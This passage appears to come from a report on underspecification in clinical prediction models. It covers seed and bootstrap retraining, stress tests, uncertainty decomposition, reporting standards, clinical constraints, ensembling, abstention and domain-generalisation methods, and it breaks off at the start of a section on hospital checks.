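If a patient's risk is uncertain, the average benefit and harm of treatment depend only on the mean of the possible risks. With a treatment threshold of 10%, a patient whose mean risk is 12% should be treated whether the interval is 11–13% or 2–30%. A patient who is told their risk is 12% already knows that the outcome is uncertain, and adding the uncertainty in the risk estimate may only confuse them.

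Riley and colleagues give the example of a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation puts his risk at 5.1%, but averaging over the plausible versions of the model gives 4.7%, which is below his threshold. His decision still depends on a single number, but developers have to account for the uncertainty to calculate it properly. Few patients will be close enough to a threshold for such a small correction to matter.

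The interval is more clearly useful when the choice includes waiting or doing another test. A further test could well change the decision for the patient with an interval of 2–30%, but probably would not for the patient with an interval of 11–13%. The same interval can also mean different things to different people. Riley and colleagues imagine two men who each have an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5%, with an interval of 0.1% to 10%. The 85-year-old with several other illnesses might reasonably ignore the upper figure, but the healthy 40-year-old might ask for more tests.

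Patients the researchers consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their prediction was. One member of a group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable that figure was. The same person accepted that some patients would not want this information, particularly if only one treatment was available. The researchers held these discussions with small groups and did not test how patients respond. International guidance on decision aids recommends caution in communicating uncertainty, because it can distress people and nobody has yet established the best way to explain it.

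The intervals that developers can readily calculate may also give false reassurance, because they cover only the uncertainty from sampling. Barreñada and colleagues found in their ovarian tumour experiment that most of the disagreement in large samples came from other sources. They recommend that doctors acknowledge this wider uncertainty when discussing treatment, but add that much of it is hard to quantify. A doctor who shows a patient the narrow interval would need to explain that another reasonable model could give a risk well outside it.

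## Which tests can developers run before release?

A developer can rebuild a model many times, changing the random seed, the sample of patients or the hospitals that supply the data, and see how much the results change. A hospital can measure how well the finished model performs on its own patients, but it usually can't run this test because it doesn't have the training data and pipeline.

### Retraining the model and stress-testing every copy

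D'Amour and colleagues used one procedure for all the neural networks they examined. It requires the pipeline, the original data and at least one stress test for a behaviour that the application needs.

1. Train the model several times, changing only the seed or another detail that should not matter.
2. Score every copy on held-out patients and confirm that the scores are practically equal.
3. Run every copy on the stress tests.
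4. Compare the spread of the stress-test scores with the spread of the held-out scores.

A wide spread in step 4 can have causes other than underspecification. If the copies with better held-out scores also do better on the stress test, they were not equivalent, and the developer can choose between them by ordinary validation. A stress test on few patients also produces scattered scores by chance. D'Amour and colleagues therefore checked whether chance could explain the spread and, where they had enough copies, how strongly held-out and stress-test scores were correlated.

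Researchers have described three kinds of stress test. In a subgroup test, the developer scores the model separately on different groups of held-out patients. The researchers did this with ten copies of a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs. Accuracy varied more between copies on some skin types than on the whole test set. To see whether chance could explain this, they repeatedly shuffled the skin-type labels and recalculated how much accuracy varied between copies. For the 798 images of one of the browner skin types, only about 3% of the shuffles gave a spread as large as the real one. This is weak evidence, because they tested four skin types, and chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme roughly 11% of the time.

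A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way. One example is the test of the diabetic eye disease networks on images from an unfamiliar type of camera. The AUROCs of the ten copies varied more on these 287 images than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, and the difference was too large to be explained by the smaller sample. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar types of camera but clearly different calibration on the unfamiliar one.

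In a matched-pair test, the developer alters a patient's data in a way that should not change the prediction, then compares the predictions before and after. For example, shifting the time of day in the kidney-injury records changed thousands of alerts, and these changes were not visible in the overall scores.

Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network that classifies everyday photographs. All had a held-out accuracy of about 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Copies that were more accurate on photographs with one kind of damage, such as pixelation, were not reliably more accurate on those with another, such as blur. With only 50 copies, however, the researchers could have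 missed a correlation of up to about 0.3. They also ran 12 stress tests on 100 copies of a language model. Most correlations between tests were weak, although some pairs designed to check the same weakness had correlations as high as 0.8.

They did not measure these correlations for clinical models. If the correlations are similar in clinical models, a developer needs a separate test for each requirement, and few copies may pass them all. For example, if 80% of copies pass each of five unrelated tests, about 33% pass all five.

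The number of copies tested matters too. Suppose that 10% of the models a pipeline could return would fail a stress test badly. Three copies have a 27% chance of including at least one of these, and ten copies have a 65% chance. The developer would need 29 copies for a 95% chance.

Published seed checks can be much smaller than that. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) describes a check with three seeds. The researchers converted heart transplant models into nomograms, which are charts for calculating a patient's risk from their characteristics. Across seeds, the AUROCs varied by a hundredth to a tenth of the width of their confidence intervals, and calibration varied somewhat more. But the researchers kept the original models fixed, so the check covered only the conversion. Finding nearly equal AUROCs also completes only step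 2, so it cannot rule out underspecification.

Training ten copies takes ten times as much computing as training one, which may be expensive for a large network. The procedure can also miss many failures. It finds only those that somebody thought to test for, and changing the seed produces only some of the models in the near-optimal set. D'Amour and colleagues say their own results underestimate the problem for this reason. A buyer should ask for every copy's stress-test results, because the released copy's results alone don't show how the next version might behave.

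### Redeveloping the model on bootstrap samples

The bootstrap procedure of Riley and Collins resamples the patients, whereas a seed check keeps them the same. The procedure needs only the development data and a model-building strategy that a computer can repeat.

1. Use the finished model to predict the risk of every patient in the development data.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size from those data.
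3. Build a new model on this sample, repeating every step of the original strategy, including tuning and the selection of variables.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.

The main output is the prediction instability plot, which shows each patient's original risk on the horizontal axis and the risks from all the new models on the vertical axis. The points lie close to the diagonal if the model is stable and spread out at the levels of risk where it is unstable.

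The mean absolute prediction error (MAPE) reduces the plot to one number per patient. If p_i is patient i's original risk and p_bi is the risk from new model b, then with B new models

MAPE_i = (1/B) Σ_b |p_bi − p_i|.

Suppose a patient's original predicted risk is 12%, and four new models give 8%, 11%, 15% and 18%. The differences are 4, 1, 3 and 6 points, so the mean absolute prediction error (MAPE) is 3.5 points. The error is measured from the original model's prediction because the patient's true risk is unknown. If the decision threshold is 10%, only the model that gives 8% would change the decision. Riley and Collins call the share of models that change the decision, here 25%, the classification instability index.

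The researchers tried the procedure on the heart attack data. A logistic regression with seven predictors, built on all 40,830 patients, had an average MAPE of 0.27 points, and the highest for any patient was about 2 points. When they built the model on 300 patients, the average was 3 points and the highest was 17. Irrelevant predictors also made predictions less stable. When they added 20 columns of random numbers to a LASSO model built on 752 patients, the average MAPE rose from 1.9 to 2.9 points.

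The developer can also average the MAPE within subgroups. In the 752-patient model without the random columns, the average was 2.7 points for women and 1.7 for men. Riley and Collins suggest the gap arose because women had somewhat higher predicted risks, which tend to be less stable. They did not consider the gap a sign of unfairness.

Refitting a regression on 200 bootstrap samples may take minutes, but a network that takes a day to train would need 200 days of computing. Decisions that a person made by eye, such as how to represent the effect of age, are hard to repeat automatically, and leaving them out will tend to make the model look more stable than it is. Since every bootstrap sample comes from the original patients, the procedure can't show what would happen at a hospital with different routines. A buyer can use the results to judge how much to trust a single patient's predicted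 risk if the hospital's patients resemble those in the development data.

Miller and Blume separate the effects of the sample and the seed by training each model 100 times on new samples, then 100 times on the same patients with new seeds. For each patient, they record the width of the range containing the middle 95% of predicted risks. They also calculate a flip rate, the share of pairs of models that put the patient on opposite sides of the threshold. If 20 of 100 models flag a patient, 1,600 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 32%.

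They tested this on simulated data with 500 training patients. The figures are for people with a true risk between 40% and 50%.

| Model | Width with new samples | Width with new seeds only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard fitting method | 26 points | 0 |
| Neural network with 281 weights and biases | 39 points | 11 points |
| Neural network with 33,841 weights and biases | 49 points | 14 points |

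In these figures, changing only the seed produced little more than a quarter of the width that new samples did, which does not support Miller and Blume's description of the two effects as comparable for neural networks. Changing the seed still moved predicted risks by more than many doctors would accept, and a bootstrap that kept the same seed throughout could miss this. A developer who fits a regression by a method with no random element does not need a seed check.

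In the heart attack data, the neural networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients, whose predicted risk was well above the 7% threshold. Much of that variation would not have changed a decision, so developers should report both how widely the predictions for each patient vary and how often that variation changes the decision.

### Leaving out one hospital at a time

When the development data come from several hospitals, the developer can train on all but one and test on the one left out. Repeating this for each hospital gives one score per hospital. The developer then usually trains the released model on all the data. The schizophrenia researchers did the same with trials instead of hospitals, training on four and testing on the fifth.

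The evening blood test shows what leaving out one hospital at a time can and cannot find. Suppose that five hospitals supply data. Four order the test only for patients with rising creatinine, and the fifth orders it for everyone. When the developer leaves out the fifth hospital, the training data cannot separate the two signals, so the pipeline may return a model that relies on the evening test. That model will have an AUROC of 0.5 at the fifth hospital. When the developer leaves out any other hospital, the training data include many patients from the fifth who had an evening test without rising creatinine, so the pipeline can learn to rely on creatinine instead.

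The developer would therefore see four good scores and perhaps one very bad one. The released model, trained on all five hospitals, would probably not have this fault, but it might have a similar one involving some other routine that all five share, so the bad score is a warning about the pipeline. The fifth hospital could also get a good score by luck, if that one training run produced a model that relies on creatinine. Repeating each round with several seeds and settings would make such luck easier to spot and help to distinguish underspecification from structural mismatch.

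With five hospitals and ten seeds, the developer has to train 50 models. Scores from small hospitals are imprecise, and five scores are too few to estimate reliably how much performance varies between hospitals. If all five hospitals order the evening test in the same way, the model will score well in every round. Epic's original sepsis model used data from three health systems, so Epic could have run this test. But if Epic had used its own definition of sepsis in every round, it would have missed one of the main problems that the Michigan researchers later found.

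A buyer should look at the range of scores across hospitals as well as the average. An average AUROC of 0.80 is more reassuring if the scores range from 0.78 to 0.82 than if they range from 0.65 to 0.90. The range is most informative for a buyer whose patients and routines resemble those of the hospitals tested.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from the model?

Sadatsafavi and colleagues, who added the variation from rebuilding a model to the usual margin of error, also give a way to calculate how much each source contributes. For a performance estimate Q, such as an AUROC,

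total variance of Q = σ²_M + σ²_V.

Here σ²_M is the variance due to the model, meaning how much Q would change if the developers had drawn another development sample. σ²_V is the variance due to the validation sample. The model's share of the total is

M² = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_V).

The calculation requires the validation data and a description of how uncertain the model's weights are, which a regression supplies. The analyst randomly draws a plausible set of weights, applies it to the validation patients, and records Q and its usual sampling variance. After many draws, the variance of the recorded values of Q is σ²_M, and the average of the sampling variances is σ²_V. Sadatsafavi and colleagues used 5,000 draws. This takes little computation for a regression because the analyst doesn't have to retrain the model. For models without such a description of their weights, the analyst can use bootstrap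 models instead, which requires the retraining described above.

For AUROC in the heart attack case study, σ_M was 0.0190 and σ_V was 0.0252. Their squares are 0.00036 and 0.00064, so M², the first square divided by the sum of both, is about 36%. The table gives results for several measures, including net benefit, which is the gain over treating everyone or treating no one, whichever is better.

| Measure | M² | 95% interval, model fixed | 95% interval, including model uncertainty |
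|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 12% | 0.038 to 0.054 | 0.037 to 0.055 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 26% | 0.006 to 0.024 | 0.005 to 0.025 |
| AUROC | 36% | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.84 |
| Observed minus predicted death rate | 73% | −2.8 to −0.7 points | −3.7 to +0.2 points |
| Calibration slope | 78% | 0.91 to 1.34 | 0.67 to 1.58 |

For the death rate, the interval lies entirely below zero when the model is held fixed, so this model overestimates the risk of death at the new site. The interval crosses zero when it includes model uncertainty. The overestimate could therefore be due to chance in the sample the developers used, and another model from the same pipeline might not have it.

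A buyer who intends to use this exact model should rely on the narrower interval, because it describes the product on offer. The wider one is more relevant to a buyer who expects updates, or to a guideline committee that would find a recommendation hard to reverse. M² can also help developers decide how to narrow an interval that is too wide. More development data would help most when M² is high, as for the calibration slope, while a larger validation study would help more when it is low, as for the Brier score. The better choice can depend on the threshold. For net benefit, M² was 58% at a threshold of 2%, 39% at 5% and 26% at 10%.

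M² depends on the size of the validation sample as well as the model's instability, so it is easy to misread as a measure of instability alone. If the validation sample in the case study had been ten times larger, σ²_V for AUROC would have been about a tenth as large and M² would have risen from 36% to 85%, even though the model would have been just as stable. Sadatsafavi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the variances alongside the shares.

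Their case study includes only uncertainty from the limited samples, not from seeds, the choice of predictors or other analyst decisions. The method could still detect some underspecification. In the evening test example, the training data fix the sum of the two weights but not how it divides between them. If the description of uncertainty reflects this, some draws will rely on creatinine and others on the evening test. The draws would then perform very differently at the hospital that tests everyone, and σ²_M would be large. They would perform alike at a hospital with the same routine as the training hospital, so the method would not detect the problem there.

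### Claims that one model beats another

Developers often justify a new model by showing that it scores higher than an older one. A one-point lead may be weak evidence that the new model is better if retraining either model with a different random seed can change its score by a point. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) calculated how large a lead must be to support a claim of superiority when seed variation is included.

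They built on earlier work by Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues, who examined medical imaging papers that claim one method outperforms another. Christodoulou's team considered a claim doubtful if there was more than a 5% chance that the higher-scoring method was no better than the other. By this standard, 86% of papers on classifying images and 53% of papers on segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or tumour, made doubtful claims. These figures did not account for seeds.

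For segmentation, the score is the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the model's outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0 to 1. Sanchez and colleagues add two terms to the squared standard error of the difference between methods A and B:

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B) / n + δ_A² + δ_B².

In the first part, s is the standard deviation of a method's scores across images, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and n is the number of test images. This part shrinks as n grows, but the new terms, in which δ is the standard deviation between seeds, do not. The researchers set δ at 0.01, or one point, after looking at studies in which the same network was trained repeatedly.

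With their typical values for s (0.197) and r (0.67), the formula gives the following minimum leads for keeping the chance of a false claim below 5%.

| Test images | Lead needed, ignoring seeds | Lead needed, counting seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.3 points |

A one-point lead has about a 24% chance of producing a false claim, even with an unlimited test set. For classification, the simulations suggest that even a six-point lead in accuracy leaves more than a 5% chance of a false claim when there are fewer than 300 test images.

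These thresholds may be too strict for large studies. The estimates of δ ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 and came from test sets of only 16 to 188 cases. Sanchez and colleagues expect seed variation to be smaller in larger test sets, although it may remain substantial in subgroups. For classification, they also applied variation measured in AUROC to accuracy. All of the data are from medical imaging, so the effect could be quite different in size for models built on patient records.

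Developers can reduce the effect of the random seed by training each method several times and comparing the averages. With ten runs per method, the minimum lead for an unlimited test set falls from 2.3 points to about 0.7. The seed matters less to a buyer choosing between two finished models, because the better model is still better even if its lead came from a lucky seed. It does matter if a vendor claims that its method is superior or will retrain the model before delivering it.

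### What the reporting and appraisal standards require

Researchers who publish a prediction model are expected to follow TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of what to report (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*). None of its 27 main items mentions instability, random seeds or repeated training. The closest is an item on describing all the steps of model building, including tuning and internal validation. Another covers performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. Two more cover differences in performance between hospitals or countries, but researchers have to report these results only "if examined".

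A study can therefore satisfy the main TRIPOD+AI checklist without measuring how much its predictions would change if the developers rebuilt the model. This may be partly because the experts settled the items at a meeting in July 2022, a year before Riley and Collins published their bootstrap procedure. Riley and Collins also co-wrote TRIPOD+AI. The checklist covers only reporting and does not prescribe how to build or test a model.

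*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of a study. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, the analysis questions deal with sample size, validation, missing data, data leakage and overfitting. Small samples and overfitting both make predictions unstable, so an assessor who uses these questions should catch some unstable models. But an adequate sample size does not guarantee that individual predictions are stable or that the model can separate signals that always occur together.

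No one appears to have published a figure for how often studies check for instability or retrain models with different seeds. Sadatsafavi and colleagues say only that reporting a model's uncertainty is "not yet universal". *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, which provides a scoring system for compliance with the whole TRIPOD+AI checklist, was published only in December 2025. The main checklist has no item on instability, so a study could score highly without checking for it.

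Reporting is poor even on more basic matters. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* assessed cancer models against the older TRIPOD checklist and concluded that reporting needed to improve. Moons and colleagues cite several reviews that found most studies of AI prediction models were poorly conducted and poorly reported. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the older version of PROBAST. Many of the studies it reviewed did not report tuning, calibration or thresholds, so a full assessment with the new version would mostly have recorded missing information.

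## Can training be changed so that a better-behaved model is returned?

If a pipeline can return many equally accurate models, a developer should be able to add a requirement to training and get a model that meets it with little or no loss of accuracy. Their experiments led D'Amour and colleagues to expect the same. In the evening blood test example, requiring the model to ignore the test selects Model A with no loss of accuracy.

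A real loss of accuracy from imposing a requirement suggests that the problem is structural or the requirement is wrong. Deleting a column from the data is seldom enough to impose a requirement. For example, the kidney-injury network could still infer the hour after its developers removed the timestamp.

### Clinicians' knowledge as a constraint

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested this idea on prostate cancer. They predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 US patients who had surgery or radiotherapy after a diagnosis in 2004 or 2005. About 75% were alive ten years after treatment. The models used 23 inputs and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting.

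Five clinicians answered a survey about how an increase in each input should affect survival if nothing else changed. The researchers used the answers and further discussion to choose nine inputs for which an increase should never raise predicted survival. These were age, a score for other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood, and two grades of how abnormal the cancer cells look.

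One of the model's decision trees might split patients at a certain PSA level and adjust predicted survival differently on each side. Under the constraint, the software rejects any split that would give the higher-PSA side better survival, and it applies the same limit to later splits. Predicted survival then falls or stays level as PSA rises in every tree, and therefore also when the model adds the trees together.

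Models trained on 68,345 patients had an AUROC of 0.77 on 17,087 held-out patients, both with and without the constraints. Without the constraints, average predicted survival rose and fell as PSA or tumour stage increased, even at values that many patients had, whereas with them it never rose.

The researchers varied the degree of underspecification by training on samples of 100 to 8,000 patients, since less data leaves more models that fit equally well. They drew 300 samples of each size. The constrained models had a higher AUROC than the unconstrained models with 100 or 200 patients and about the same AUROC with more. The two models' predictions for the same patient differed most in the smallest samples. The difference shrank as the samples grew, then levelled off above zero. More data therefore did not make the unconstrained model match the clinicians' expectations.

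Sample size is an imperfect proxy for underspecification because small samples also make predictions vary by chance. Vallon and colleagues acknowledge that this variation may account for part of the gap. Both models were tested on patients from the same database as the training patients. The study is good evidence that these constraints did not reduce accuracy, but it did not test whether the constrained model works better on patients from elsewhere.

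### Mistaken constraints

Constraints do harm if the belief behind them is false. When Vallon and colleagues reversed all nine constraints, forcing predicted survival to rise with age, PSA and the other constrained variables, accuracy fell at every sample size. A developer would notice such a large mistake, but could easily miss a single wrong constraint that affects few patients.

For example, both a fever and an abnormally low temperature are warning signs in a serious infection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 9,000 patients have a normal temperature and a 4% risk of death, 1,000 have a fever and a 20% risk, and 20 have a low temperature and a 30% risk. If the model's predicted risk may never fall as temperature rises, the best it can do is give the 20 cold patients the same risk as those with a normal temperature, about 4%. The AUROC drops only from 0.639 to 0.634.

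A constraint can lower a model's accuracy even when the belief behind it is true. In the 1997 pneumonia data, patients with asthma survived more often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A constraint that asthma must not lower the predicted risk would make a model of those data less accurate, but safer for deciding who can go home. Judging such a constraint requires knowing how the hospital treated the patients, which the accuracy score does not show.

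### What clinicians made of the constrained model

Vallon and colleagues also asked six clinicians to compare constrained and unconstrained models on 216 patients, 36 per clinician. For each patient, the clinician saw one chart per model, showing the five inputs that most influenced the prediction and whether each raised or lowered it. Without knowing how the models differed, the clinician chose the chart they thought was better.

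Clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), no more often than expected by chance. They were more likely to choose it when the two models' explanations of the patient's prediction differed greatly (p = 0.031). Vallon and colleagues see this trend as early evidence that clinicians' preferences could one day guide training. The evidence is weak because only one clinician judged each patient and the models were trained on just 400 patients.

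The charts may also be badly suited to the task, because each shows one patient at one PSA level, while the constraint governs how predicted survival changes as PSA rises. Explanations can also depend on the random seed. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained networks to recommend doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two networks that differed only in their seed shared, on average, about two-thirds of their five most influential inputs for the same patient.

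### Averaging retrained models

Averaging requires no clinical knowledge. The developer trains the model k times with different seeds and averages the predicted risks. If a patient's predicted risk has a standard deviation of s between seeds, the average of k models has a standard deviation of s/√k. If s is 3 percentage points, the average of ten models would have a standard deviation of about one point.

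The average is steadier because it is close to the centre of the models that the pipeline tends to return, but that centre can be wrong. At the hospital that gives everyone an evening blood test, Model A predicts a 2% risk for the 9,000 lower-risk patients and Model B predicts 20%, so the average is 11%. With a threshold of 10%, the hospital would flag all 10,000 patients, as it would with Model B alone.

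An average of several copies can therefore do worse than the best copy, depending on how many of them behave badly. If two copies in ten were like Model B and eight were like Model A, the average for lower-risk patients would be 5.6% and the hospital would flag the right people. The average rises above the threshold once more than 44% of the copies rely on the evening test. Averaging is still a reasonable protection against picking one of the worst copies, since held-out validation can't identify the best one. It does not remove errors that the copies share, and the same limit applies to combined polygenic scores and to replicates of the DNA sequence models.

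### Deferring to a clinician

When retrained models give different predictions for a patient, the system can abstain and leave the decision to a clinician. Black and colleagues train several networks with different seeds and use a statistical test to decide when to abstain. The system gives the most common answer only if a vote that lopsided would occur less than 5% of the time when the two leading answers were equally likely.

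With two possible answers, at least nine of ten networks must agree. Five networks can never meet the standard, because even a unanimous vote would arise from coin tosses 6.25% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. For any patient, the rule has at most a 5% chance of giving a different answer from the one most models from that pipeline would give.

The table shows results for three medical datasets, using ten networks per system. "Single networks disagree" is the share of test cases on which at least two of 24 networks gave different answers. The error rates in the last column are calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

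| | Single networks disagree | System abstains | Error with ordinary voting | Error when the system answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin dose | 9.8% | 5.0% | 31.2% | 30.5% |
| Epileptic seizures | 6.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Colon tissue images | 3.7% | 3.2% | 7.2% | 5.6% |

Whenever two of these systems both answered a test case, they agreed. But for warfarin, the answers were hardly more accurate than before. Nearly all the networks shared most of the mistakes, so abstaining removed arbitrary differences between systems but left most of the errors. The systems can also abstain much more often on small datasets. On a credit dataset with 800 records, the system abstained on 29% of cases.

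*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* tested a stricter rule on medical images, under which the system answers only if all the networks agree. Its answers were more accurate than a single network's, but it answered fewer cases. Some errors remained on chest X-rays because all the networks misread certain images in the same way. On breast ultrasound scans, measured stability fell with two of the four types of network. The measure does not count a scan as stable if a second group of networks abstained on it, so the fall does not show that the groups gave conflicting answers more often.

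Abstentions could also alert staff to a problem after a change of routine. Models A and B agree on every patient at the training hospital, so a system containing both would never abstain there. At the hospital that tests everyone, they would disagree on 9,000 of the 10,000 patients. Staff could not review that many, but they would know something was wrong. But if every copy relied on the evening test, the system would flag every patient and never abstain.

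### Training for relations that hold across hospitals

Domain generalisation uses data from several hospitals and favours relations between inputs and outcome that are the same in all of them, in the hope that they will also hold at the next hospital. One method is anchor regression. Ordinary regression minimises the sum of squared errors over all patients. Anchor regression minimises

sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × Σ_h n_h × (mean error at hospital h)²,

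where n_h is the number of patients at hospital h and the developer chooses γ. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary regression. A higher γ adds a penalty if predictions are too high on average at one hospital and too low at another.

When the problem is underspecification, pooling the hospitals' data may achieve much of what the penalty does. Suppose the training data include the hospital that gives everyone an evening test. Model B predicts a 20% risk for every patient there, but the actual rate is 3.8%, so it would incur a large penalty. Its ordinary squared error there is also high, so training without any penalty would already select Model A. The penalty matters mainly in cases of structural mismatch, where an unstable signal improves predictions across the pooled data.

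Benchmarks on hospital records mostly find that special training methods have little advantage over ordinary training. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) predicted deaths among US intensive-care patients, training in three regions and testing in the South. The AUROC was 0.879 with ordinary training and 0.856 to 0.876 with seven special methods. This was an easy test, because a model trained only on southern patients scored only 0.852. Over five repeats with new data splits and starting weights, the standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.015 for ordinary training and 0.007 to 0.020 for the others. The special methods therefore did not consistently reduce the spread between retrained models.

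The researchers then added a misleading column that matched the outcome for 80–100% of patients in each training region but only 10% in the South. With ordinary training, the AUROC fell to 0.305, worse than guessing, and no special method exceeded 0.400. The choice of validation patients made a bigger difference. When the researchers chose the model settings using a separate group of patients for whom the column carried no information, ordinary training reached 0.678 and the best special method 0.733. A developer with data from one unusual hospital may therefore gain more by using it for validation than by changing the training method.

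Changes over time gave a similar result. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used records from one Boston hospital. The AUROC of a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010 fell by 0.09 on patients from 2017–2019, enough to miss about one more of every 11 sepsis cases. Methods meant to make models more robust, trained on data up to 2016, did about as well as ordinary training on the same years. Adding the later years to ordinary training raised the AUROC by up to 0.049. Guo and colleagues trained 20 networks for each setting but compared their average scores, which do not show how much the networks differed.

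Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues set a harder test (*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, 2023), using four intensive-care databases from Europe and the US. AUROC fell by as much as 0.21 when models trained on one database were tested on another. The researchers then compared ordinary training with five special methods, training on three databases at a time and testing on the fourth. The table gives the AUROCs for kidney injury with ordinary training and three of the methods.

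| | Netherlands | Switzerland | US, many hospitals | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| VREx (evens out error between sites) | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 |
| CORAL (aligns the network's internal data between sites) | 0.851 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.822 |
| GroupDRO (gives more weight to the worst site) | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |

VREx gave the largest improvement in the study, on the Swiss data, but did much worse than ordinary training on the other three databases. A developer could not have known in advance which result to expect. GroupDRO was never significantly worse than ordinary training and was significantly better in two of 12 comparisons across all the tasks. Since the researchers counted any difference with p < 0.1 as significant, chance alone would produce about one such difference in 12 comparisons. Ordinary training on pooled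 data helped, and the resulting models generally matched the best model trained on a single database.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They applied anchor regression, and a decision-tree version of it, to nine databases with about 400,000 patients. The tree version reduced squared error in predicting creatinine a day ahead by about 1% at four of the nine sites and 3% at a Chinese children's hospital. These gains are small, but at some sites a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many patients to match them.

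The gains also depend on choosing a good value of γ. Leaving out one training database at a time, the usual way to choose it, generally gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too low for the most unusual sites. Results varied between sites and tasks. Londschien and colleagues also estimated that the outside data were as useful as data from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients for most of the larger adult databases, but only about 100 for some predictions at the children's hospital. Once a typical site had 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own, the outside data added nothing.

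There is little evidence from outside intensive care. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* cites work by Hai and colleagues that found domain generalisation effective for predicting which patients with diabetes would return to hospital.

### Larger samples and larger models

As in the heart disease studies, Miller and Blume found that redrawing the training sample changed individual predictions less with 5,000 patients than with 500, although predictions from neural networks still varied more than those from logistic regression. But larger samples from the same hospitals do not solve the problem of the evening blood test.

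Larger networks seem to help only if they are more accurate. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* compared 50 copies of a small version of a network with 50 copies of a large version. On retinal scans, the large version raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by about 10 percentage points. On blood cells, abdominal scans and chest X-rays, accuracy and agreement hardly changed.

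Studies disagree on whether complex models transfer better between hospitals than simple ones. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared a European university hospital with a Boston one and found that simple models such as logistic regression transferred more reliably than gradient boosting or neural networks. But Lee and colleagues found that, for kidney injury, neural networks kept their accuracy at outside hospitals much better than logistic regression did.

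### Models pretrained on millions of records

A health-record foundation model is a large network that developers pretrain on many patients' records using a general task, such as predicting the next entry. They then adapt it to a particular task, often with far fewer patients. Pretraining exposes the network to more varied records, which could help it separate signals that coincide at a single hospital. It could also lead the network to learn the routines that most hospitals share.

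There is some evidence that these models are more robust to change. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* reports an advantage as patients and care change over time. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes moving a model between health systems where more than 20% of the medical codes did not match. The model outperformed the alternatives they tested after the researchers aligned the codes and supplied a few local examples, so the result depends on local preparation as well as pretraining.

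For intensive care, Londschien and colleagues compare their method with a large foundation model that Burger and colleagues built in 2025. At a new site, the foundation model was as useful as data from several thousand local patients, and the much simpler tree models were similarly useful. Burger's team also found that quadrupling the outside data improved performance about as much as doubling the local data.

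These results describe average performance. To measure underspecification, researchers would have to repeat the pretraining with several seeds, adapt every copy to the same task, and compare the copies' predictions for individual patients at several hospitals. No such study of health records appears to be available, perhaps because each pretraining run is expensive. Repeating only the cheaper adaptation step would miss any variation that arises during pretraining, but it might reveal substantial disagreement between copies, since the 50 copies of each medical-image network started from the same pretrained network and still disagreed on up to half of the images.

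One recent result suggests that arbitrary choices in pretraining can matter. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) compares two ways of assembling the record sequences used to train a model. On data from the Boston hospital, the AUROC for death in hospital was 0.836 with one and 0.868 with the other. With a different way of coding the entries, the figures were 0.739 and 0.831. For admission to intensive care, the choice made almost no difference (0.911 and 0.913). These comparisons use a single seed, so some of the gaps may be due to chance in training. Models trained on the better sequences also scored higher on held-out patients, so ordinary validation could have identified the better method. It remains untested whether two pretrained models with equal scores would give different predictions for the same patient.

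## What do hospitals check before use, and what must they check?

A hospital that buys a prediction model usually gets one finished version, which it can test on its own patients. A careful hospital first tests the model on past records, then runs it on current patients without showing anyone the results. It then adjusts the threshold, launches the model in a few wards and keeps checking how it performs.

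### Past records

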